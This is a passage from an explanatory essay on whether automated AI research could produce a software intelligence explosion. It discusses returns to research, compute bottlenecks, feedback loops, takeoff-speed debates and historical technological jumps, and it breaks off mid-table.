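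Past growth in computing power may also have inflated the measured gains in efficiency. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that computing power and software improved together over the years the estimates cover. Some algorithms work much better in large models, so part of what looks like software progress may come from having more computing power. The usual estimates of r would then be too high for an explosion in which computing power stays fixed.

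Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, progress would eventually stop if compute stopped growing, however clever the automated researchers were. But they also point out that developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build larger ones. If developers had expected their computing power to stay the same, they might have looked for different algorithms.

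Existing estimates of r for AI mostly use training efficiency, but an automated research team grows when models need less compute to run. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for the two. The proxies for research labour are also crude, because a company's headcount includes its sales staff, and counting people gives a new graduate the same weight as a leading scientist.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas measured the input in dollars and reached a more sceptical conclusion in November 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they show that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

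If progress is measured in points on a logarithmic scale, a rise in the resources needed per point is weaker evidence that ideas are getting harder to find than it seems. Each extra point on Epoch AI's ECI takes about 17% more effective compute, by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. With unchanged chips and algorithms, each point would therefore take more compute than the last, even if finding ideas were as easy as ever. And as with Moore's law, even if ideas are getting harder to find, r could be above or below 1.

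### More researchers or better ones

The equation treats an improvement in AI as an increase in the number of researchers. Tadepalli objects that this makes quantity a perfect substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks that AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the remaining tasks and eventually hold up everything else. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, so each gets less. Growth accelerates only if cumulative research effort produces more than one doubling of each for every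 doubling of effort. (For capability, what has to double is the most research that people and AI could do together if computing power were unlimited.)

The tenfold limit on research that is 90% automated holds only if no task can make up for any other. Tadepalli's central assumption is that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less work on others, which raises the limit to about 370-fold. How much a small remaining human share limits research therefore depends on how well tasks can substitute for one another, which is very hard to measure.

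Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability from METR's time horizons and the returns for efficiency from the studies of algorithmic progress.

| Type of progress | Central estimate of returns | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

In his simulations, both are above 1 in 49% of cases. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of cases, so it is more likely to be what prevents an explosion. No explosion happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while one happens in 85% of the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs.

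The 49% is not the probability of a sudden takeoff, because Tadepalli leaves out the need for computing power for training and experiments, which could slow or stop progress. His definition of an explosion also concerns what happens as technology improves without limit, so it doesn't specify how long that takes or whether AI reaches a ceiling first.

Returns can be above 1 at first and then fall. Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways in which AI could cause a temporary "growth spurt" instead of lasting acceleration. If two processes each accounted for half the cost of training a model, and AI made one almost free but couldn't improve the other, training would become only about twice as efficient. Some kinds of software also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

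In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare research to picking apples, with AI able to reach only those below a certain height. They suggest that AI agents will do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where they can test ideas cheaply. Pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of making a language model, is harder for agents to improve because testing whether a change works at full scale requires a long and expensive run. If they are right, the first results of automation could look spectacular but be a poor guide to later progress. But a more capable AI can reach higher, so these early limits may not be permanent.

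An acceleration could also be limited to some fields. AI might get rapidly better at designing algorithms, and at mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, but improve much more slowly at work that depends on scarce data or human judgement. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all fields. Software efficiency would then grow explosively without producing superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, unless the systems found better ways to learn in other fields.

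### How strong the loop was in 2026

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues use a broader condition that also applies while people still do part of the work. Three numbers have to multiply to more than 1:

- the returns to research, r
- the percentage increase in research effort from one more ECI point
- the number of ECI points gained from a given percentage increase in algorithmic efficiency.

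They put the first at about 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled every year. They put the third at 6.5, which means that increasing efficiency about 2.7-fold adds 6.5 points to the ECI. The loop therefore sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

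The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive, though Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and at that rate the loop would have to be nearly twice as strong to sustain itself.

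Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong. Much of the difference between these estimates could come from different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. If we put those into Cunningham and colleagues' calculation instead of Anthropic's fourfold gain, the loop would have to be about 3½ to 7 times as strong.

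These results are consistent with Eth and Davidson. A loop can be too weak while people do most of the research and become strong enough once AI does nearly all of it. Cunningham and colleagues expect each ECI point to add more to research as models improve, and their average of 9% per point wouldn't reveal such a change. If productivity had risen by only 10% over the first eight points and the rest of the fourfold gain had come in the last eight, the recent gain would average more than 17% per point, above the threshold. There is no public data on how the gain was distributed across the points.

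The returns to research are uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year and efficiency isn't keeping up, r is below 1. In a 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Companies could reduce the uncertainty considerably by publishing how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI systems that do research.

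A software loop too weak to accelerate progress by itself could still do so in combination with other loops. In a 2026 working paper, Davidson, Houlden and the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek worked out when several technologies that improve one another will accelerate together. Better AI earns more money, for example, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strengths of these loops are added together. If the software loop had a strength of 0.7 and the loops through the economy added 0.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate, although neither would be enough alone. But it takes time to turn money into working data centres, so an acceleration that depended on that investment would probably be slower than one from software alone.

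## Whether computing power and experiments set the pace

An AI company can improve its software without building a new data centre, but its researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. Suppose a company ran a million AI researchers on the chips it already owns. They would take up some of those chips themselves and have to share the rest to test new training methods. The number of ideas might rise a thousandfold while the number of experiments stayed the same or fell. Tom Davidson thinks a software intelligence explosion is plausible, but in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) he calls this the best objection to it.

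### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on what parallel processors can achieve. If a share f of a job goes s times as fast and the rest stays at its old speed, the whole job goes

1/[(1 − f) + f/s]

times as fast. This is now known as Amdahl's law. Suppose AI research takes nine hours of thinking and programming for every hour spent waiting for an experiment. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the ten hours shrink to 1.9, and research goes 5.3 times as fast. At a hundred times the speed, research goes 9.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking leaves the hour of waiting, so the limit is tenfold. If experiments take up half the time, the limit is only twofold.

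The law assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions. If thinking took very little time, they would presumably choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and test more ideas on small models. If they could learn as much from a tenth of the experiments, the limit in the first example would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. So the limit also depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

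### Complements and substitutes

Economists often answer such questions with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Applied to AI research, it is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power available for research, L is the amount of research labour, and α is the weight of computing power. ρ describes how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. Many papers instead use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The two inputs are complements when ρ is below 0 (σ below 1), meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other, and substitutes when ρ is above 0 (σ above 1). When ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^α·L^(1−α).

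The table shows how much faster research goes when labour increases but computing power stays fixed, with α at 0.5.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |

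When ρ is −1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, and α is the share of the work that can't be sped up. Aschenbrenner's estimate that a millionfold increase in researchers would make research ten times as fast falls between the rows for ρ = −0.4 and ρ = −0.2.

Davidson has heard that estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate of σ = 0.7 for US manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.4. They argued that complementarity this strong would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

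The table assumes that labour can grow freely, but AI labour also needs chips. A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* guesses that a fivefold cut in computing power would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 while people do the research, but by a factor of 3.5 once AI does it. If so, automation would make a company more dependent on its chips, even if it also made each experiment more useful.

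A ceiling also changes the condition for progress to keep accelerating. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that r above 1, the condition from the previous section, is enough if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight. With a weight of one half, r for labour and computing power together would have to be above 2. If σ is below 1, limited computing power eventually holds research back, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

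### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu were the first to try to estimate σ for leading AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, so they could examine how companies changed the mix of the two. If salaries double relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will use about six times as much research compute per employee when σ is 2.58, and the same amount as before when σ is 0.

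Their simpler model gave that high figure, 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. Their alternative model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. It assumes that researchers need tests close in size to the company's largest models, so a tenfold increase in model size means each test needs ten times as much computing power. This model gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

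The estimates differ because models grew faster than computing got cheaper. A unit of computing power became cheaper relative to a researcher's salary, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. That looks like substitution between computing and researchers if the price of computing is measured per unit, and like complementarity if it is measured per experiment.

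We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio were a different constant, the estimate of σ would not change, but it would if the ratio changed over time. The assumption is a particular problem for the alternative model, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. That puts the ratio of research to training compute at nine to one instead of one to three, although the two figures may not define research in the same way.

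The result for raw computing power also depends on how the price of computing is calculated. A different method lowered Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold for complements. They describe this result as qualitatively similar. It is similar in one respect, because with equal weights a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at more than 300 times the current pace, which would hardly restrain the early part of a takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

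### Davidson's replies

Davidson accepts that computing power could become a bottleneck, but doubts that figures from manufacturing can be used to predict when. In the studies that produced those figures, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by a factor of about two, whereas a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Most of the studies also measure short-term effects, before firms can reorganise. Estimates over longer periods show weaker bottlenecks, and Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

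He adds that AI labour would become smarter and faster as well as more plentiful. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. Economic estimates based on the number of workers leave out this effect. But eight guesses don't tell us much, and they concern differences between people who all have experience running experiments.

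Davidson also points out that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method halves the computing power needed for a given result, the company can run twice as many. A skeptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that those models keep growing. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. If experiments of that size were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

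This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly require near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence that progress would continue with a fixed stock of chips, because total computing power grew enormously in the same period. A reader made a related point in the LessWrong discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. In 13 years, computing power for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-million-fold, while the equivalent amount of research labour had grown perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. If ρ is −0.4 and computing and labour have equal weights, the growth in computing beyond the growth in labour could not have sped up research by as much as sixfold. Either companies gained remarkably little from the extra chips or the simple formula doesn't hold over such a wide range.

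Davidson seems to put the most weight on the reply that some ways of improving AI may not need compute-heavy experiments. In the formula, the scarcer input holds back all progress when ρ is below 0, but a company needs only one route that works. For instance, it might learn enough from small tests, or make a lot of progress by improving the software around an existing model. Nobody knows whether any of these routes leads as far as superintelligence.

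He also finds the low maximum speeds implausible. A ρ of −0.4 implies that trillions of superintelligent researchers with today's chips could not speed up software progress even sixfold. He thinks they could do much more by designing better experiments, running smaller ones and optimising every part of the software. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement about researchers nobody has observed, and he admits that a skeptic could accept a low maximum speed.

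Davidson says the exact value of ρ within his range makes little difference in the early stages. That seems to understate its effect. In the table, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research 32 times as fast when ρ is 0, but only 10 times as fast when it is −0.2. Still, even a tenfold speedup, if it lasted, would be enough to produce the decade of progress in a year that Aschenbrenner describes.

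Davidson ends with a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

### When better methods need larger models

Computing power can also limit progress after researchers have found a good idea, because some methods help mainly in large models. In one set of experiments described in Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026), a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at a training budget of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, it would need over 20,000 times less.

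Most of that gain came from two innovations, and the gain grew as companies trained larger models, so a research team with a fixed stock of chips couldn't count on it. The evidence is limited because the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, and the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation across another five orders of magnitude.

Ho also explains why researchers test ideas at scale. Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas look good only at large scale. Training a model to reason at length, for example, would probably have been wasted effort with GPT-2, but became very useful with much larger models. A team that ran only small experiments could therefore reject the most important ideas.

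Better data may offer a way around this. Ho thinks much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from selecting and generating better training data, which may depend less on the size of the model. He also estimates that software improves about tenfold a year. Some analyses of a software explosion had assumed threefold, and the higher figure makes an explosion more likely. On balance he leans against extreme acceleration, but he gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. That is within Davidson's range for a very similar event, so the two disagree less in their forecasts than in their arguments.

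New chips would relieve the shortage, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger expansions take longer to plan and build. For a year or two, companies could keep enlarging their training runs fivefold a year by giving them a bigger share of the available chips. This would leave fewer chips for experiments, perhaps just as AI researchers became able to use more.

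### Three feedback loops

AI could also help make the chips. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three feedback loops and give rough estimates for each.

| Feedback loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates through this loop alone | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | improves algorithms, data and training methods | about three months to train a new model | about 50% | about a trillionfold |
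| Chip technology | designs better chips and ways of making them | months to adapt factories, and about a year to make as many chips as already exist | about 65% | about a millionfold |
| Chip production | controls robots that build and run chip factories | years to build a factory | about 80% | about 100,000-fold |

The software loop has the shortest delay but is the least likely to accelerate by itself, because software would have to keep yielding large improvements from a fixed stock of chips. Chip production can accelerate more easily, because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design then makes growth accelerate. With all three loops running, Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 90%. Their estimate leaves out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

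A takeoff that had to wait for new factories could well accelerate without being sudden. In the gradual scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up as AI takes over chip design and manufacturing. In another, software efficiency quickly improves about a thousandfold, then slows until better chips become available. In the fastest, software improves at least a millionfold, enough to produce technology that shortens the delays in making chips.

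Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also expect AI's effects to come through the wider economy. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that besides reasoning, researchers have to act independently, handle many kinds of information and keep track of long projects. They think that by the time AI can do all of this, it will be able to do most other jobs too, and that automating those jobs will create more value. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises their historical evidence, including an estimate that research and development accounts for only about 20% of labour productivity growth.

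Their argument is mainly about where economic value will come from, so it doesn't rule out a software explosion inside one company. AI companies control their own working methods and can generate the data needed to automate them, which gives them a head start in automation over hospitals or builders. But if AI research and ordinary work need the same abilities, there may be only a short period when AI can do the research but not the other work. Much of the acceleration would then depend on how quickly the rest of the economy could adopt AI and build chips.

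### Shortening a training run

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider a takeoff of minutes, hours or days very unlikely, partly because a new leading model takes about three months to train. Training time is one component of what Ord calls generation time. Ten generations of three months each would take two and a half years, but if the first took three months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, all ten would take a little over 13 months.

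Training runs could physically take less than three months. Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient algorithms could progressively shorten both training runs and experiments. Suppose efficiency triples between two models while the number of chips stays the same. The company can train the new model for 90 days, as before, and use three times as much effective compute. It can also match the previous model's effective compute in 30 days, or use about 1.7 times as much in 52 days. A shorter run therefore gives up some of the improvement that the new algorithms could have brought.

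So far, companies have chosen longer training runs. If research became much faster, a long run would be less attractive, because better methods might appear before it finished. A company could finish a run sooner by using more of its chips at once, if the training method could use them, but other experiments would then have to wait.

AI could also improve a model after its main training, by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. Davidson and colleagues say that developers could implement and test some of these changes in a day, and that individual changes have matched the benefit of a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. They expect such gains to diminish, after which the length of full training runs would again limit progress. As a theoretical upper limit, they suggest that effective compute might eventually double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. We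 can't infer from this limit, or from the possibility of shorter runs, how soon AI could reach such a pace.

### Davidson's 2023 model and its successors

In 2023, Davidson tried to combine software, hardware and investment in a compute-centric model of takeoff. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the model ranks AI systems by the effective compute needed to train them. The speed of takeoff depends partly on how much more compute is needed to go from AI that can automate 20% of the economy to AI that can automate all of it. In the model, AI speeds up research as it takes over more tasks, while rising investment pays for more chips. Davidson's median estimate for going from 20% to 100% was about three years. Even with very aggressive inputs, takeoff in the model lasted months.

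The model is now mainly of historical interest, and more specialised ones have replaced it. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models the software loop in more detail but leaves out chip research and rising investment. It holds the computing power for experiments constant while AI labour grows with software efficiency. The newer work on how software, chips and the economy interact is the 2026 paper by Davidson, Houlden, Halperin and Korinek, and the models by Cunningham and colleagues that build on it. These papers make the assumptions clearer, but they can't provide the missing measurement of how well labour replaces experiments.

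### How to measure the substitution

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on shaky data and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the most direct test, in which an AI company would randomly give its teams different numbers of researchers and amounts of computing power, then compare their progress. Random assignment would avoid a problem with historical data, in which companies hired people and bought chips at the same time, often for the same reasons.

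Such a trial would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues propose varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The last question is important because doubling everything may not double progress if teams duplicate each other's work.

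Managers' answers about a doubling of labour would probably be too imprecise to distinguish between values of ρ. With the weights used in the table, twice the labour makes research 38% faster if ρ is −0.4, 41% faster if it is 0 and 46% faster if it is 0.5. With a hundred times the labour, research would go about 4, 10 or 30 times as fast for the same values of ρ. A company can't hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could give some teams a hundred times as many AI agents while keeping their computing power for experiments fixed. The result would apply only to the agents and tasks in the trial, and more capable agents might make better use of each experiment.

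## Whether large jumps in technology are rare

Even if AI research never ran short of ideas or chips, AI could improve in many small steps or in a few large ones. People who expect small steps may still expect fast progress. They claim that each AI system will be only a little better than the one before, so the world will have lived with nearly superintelligent AI before superintelligence arrives. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began the best-known debate about this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

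### Many small innovations or one large one

Yudkowsky thought a single project could find the right design for a general intelligence, and that its AI could then improve itself until it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson, an economist, replied that most growth comes from a huge number of small innovations, few of which matter much outside their own industry. Firms copy, buy and license each other's ideas, so a company with a better tool usually gains a modest lead and later loses it. He expected many firms to contribute to AI and none to get far ahead.

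One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart planned to use his tools to build better tools, and those to build still better ones. The tools were good, but his laboratory never dominated even the computer industry. Yudkowsky replied that this feedback loop was too weak because better software didn't improve the researchers' brains.

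Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson emphasised a large stock of knowledge and skills, which takes a long time to build up, while Yudkowsky emphasised the basic design. Language models have since provided some evidence for each view. The models have a simple and general design, as Yudkowsky expected. But they depend on an enormous amount of human writing, and several companies have models of similar ability, both of which fit Hanson's view better.

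Hanson is probably right that innovation has so far come mostly in small steps, but his argument assumes that rivals have time to catch up. If AI made research twenty times as fast, a company with a six-month lead would be ten years of ordinary progress ahead, even if that progress came in small steps.

### From chimpanzees to people

Yudkowsky's main historical evidence for a jump was the gap between chimpanzees and people, whose ancestors separated only six or seven million years ago. If fairly steady changes to the brain led to such a difference in power, steady improvements to AI might lead to a similar one.

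Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, replied that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the abilities that made humans powerful. Chimpanzees' ancestors gained nothing from being good at science. Once our own ancestors began to benefit from tools and language, evolution started to improve the relevant abilities, and they rose quickly. That rise is little evidence of how fast AI will improve, because AI developers already measure the abilities they want and work on them at every stage.

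This reply is sound but incomplete. Developers train models largely to predict text and solve problems with checkable answers, and an ability such as running a long research project may come as a side effect. Developers could still find a large, easy gain when they first train models for that ability directly.

The timing of human history also weakens the case for a jump. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and farming about 12,000, so people with roughly modern brains spent 96% of their history without farms. This fits Chollet's point that most human ability lies in what civilisation has built up. AI systems could accumulate knowledge far faster than people did, but they would still have to accumulate it.

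### Why weaker AI should come first

Christiano made the continuity claim testable by forecasting that world output will complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. He later put the chance of a slow takeoff in this sense at 70%.

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build it first. If an incredibly capable AI could double the economy in a year, a slightly worse one might make it grow by 50%, which would already be extraordinary. He expected the gap between the two to be a matter of years. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he writes that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He thinks weaker systems will already have radically transformed the world by then.

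The argument doesn't work for things that are useless until they are complete, such as a bridge that reaches 95% of the way across a river. AI that does 95% of a job might be similar if people still have to do the rest at their old speed. Christiano expects human help to become less and less important before it disappears, so removing it will make only a modest difference. This seems likely for jobs that a company can reorganise around the machine, but less likely for jobs in which the last few tasks are essential.

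The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan draws a more cautious conclusion from the same observation. He predicted in September 2026 that even fully automating the tasks in most cognitive jobs would cause no discontinuity, because people would still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. His precedent is software engineering, where many teams have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. If he is right, the small steps will continue but won't lead to an explosion while people remain in the process.

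### How fast a "slow" takeoff is

An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year. The world economy's fastest sustained growth, between 1950 and 1973, was just under 5% a year, which doubles output in a little over 14 years. Even the eight-year doubling in Christiano's sequence would require 9% a year, nearly twice that record.

The change could also be abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example that assumes AI can fully replace human labour and that its output triples every year. The table shows the results with human output fixed at 100.

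| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. This takeoff therefore barely counts as slow, even though annual growth rises from 2% to 100% in those four years. If AI output quadrupled every year, the economy would grow by only about 50% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast. AI output grows at a constant percentage rate in both cases, so neither involves a jump.

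Under this test, a takeoff could count as slow even if three years of 3% growth were followed by one year of 83% growth. Output would double over those four years, and the test requires only that this happen before the first one-year doubling. The research group AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found them only in the fourth millennium BC, for which the figures are very uncertain.

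Christiano also wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) called this wording disingenuous, because the impact comes sooner only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes reachable, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually put that date later. On the graph he considers correct, the slow curve starts to rise slightly before the fast one peaks, and it peaks later. His complaint about the wording is fair, but it doesn't affect the test.

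A more serious problem is that output depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI. If a company built a superintelligence before hospitals and construction firms had made much use of earlier systems, there might be no four-year doubling in output first, even if AI had improved smoothly. New technology can also lower measured output while firms spend time and money reorganising.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, prefers to measure progress in physical technology. She asks readers to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in one calendar year. She suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical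 world. They could agree with Christiano about every future benchmark score and still disagree with him about takeoff.

### The search for historical jumps

Katja Grace and others at AI Impacts studied how often technology has jumped. For each trend, they extended earlier progress as a straight line or an exponential, then asked how many years the newest record would have taken at the old rate. They called a jump "large" if it equaled more than 100 years of progress at that rate, and "moderate" if it equaled 10 to 100 years. A jump was "robust" if it was clear and didn't depend on one particular way of extending the trend.

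Grace (2020) examined 37 trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* and counted ten events that caused large, robust jumps and five that caused moderate ones. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, carried a short message in hours; a ship would have taken more than a week. The George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931, had nearly twice the span of any earlier bridge. According to Grace (2015), researchers made about 150 years of progress in the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct when they discovered a new class of materials in 1986.

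Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case. The Hiroshima bomb weighed 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, or 3,400 times its own weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2025) estimates that the jump in explosive power per kilogram was equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, when each doubling would have taken some six centuries. But early nuclear weapons were not clearly better than TNT in explosive power per dollar.

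Commenters on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* disagree about how to interpret the atomic bomb. One says that much of the technological progress was in producing uranium and plutonium, so the physics of the explosion doesn't fully explain why the bomb arrived so suddenly. Another objects that people can make almost any discontinuity disappear by picking the right metric and time window. The second commenter has a point, because a city's inhabitants care how much destructive power one aircraft can carry, regardless of cost, though a general worried about the budget in 1945 might reasonably have chosen a measure that included cost.

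### What base rate this gives for AI

Grace's figures imply roughly one large robust jump per trend per thousand years, or a chance of about 1% per decade for any one trend. That rate is probably too high for a typical technology, because the trends were not a random sample. AI Impacts (2015) says that it did not try to pick arbitrary trends, and Discover magazine reported that the project offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples of abrupt change. Paying people to find jumps turns up more of them than random sampling would. Even so, some of the trends had no large jumps. For example, AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress* lists no jump of more than ten years in the energy of particle accelerators.

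The study found no jump of more than ten years in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth about four years of progress. AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, did not produce a ten-year jump in image recognition either.

The 1% figure is hard to apply to AI today, because AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. The ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year, so a ten-year jump would be 140 points. It rose only about 30 points from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-6 Astra two years later. If a laboratory made all that progress overnight, most people would be astonished, but the jump would be far too small for AI Impacts to count. The study gives a good reason to doubt that AI will make a century's progress at once, but it is much weaker evidence about jumps of one to five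 years, which could be enough to matter.

The causes of past jumps may be more informative than their frequency. Nuclear weapons and the new superconductors relied on physical phenomena that engineers had not used before, while the bridge required a very large investment in a single project. AI companies also spend heavily on single training runs, and a new training method could have an effect like that of a newly discovered phenomenon. Reasoning models may be a mild example, since Epoch AI found that they started from a higher level and improved faster. The jump was small enough that other companies caught up within months.

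### Emergent abilities

A dispute about language models also centred on the choice of metric. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in small models but present in large ones, so researchers could not predict them by extrapolating from the small models' results. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple sums, such as three-digit addition, over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. If abilities could appear without warning, a slightly larger model might be far more dangerous than the last.

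Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in a 2023 paper asking whether emergent abilities were a mirage. They pointed out that many tests give no credit unless the whole answer is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets a ten-digit answer entirely right with probability q¹⁰. In the table, the share of wrong digits halves at every step.

| Digits right | Ten-digit answers entirely right |
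|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 97.5% | 78% |

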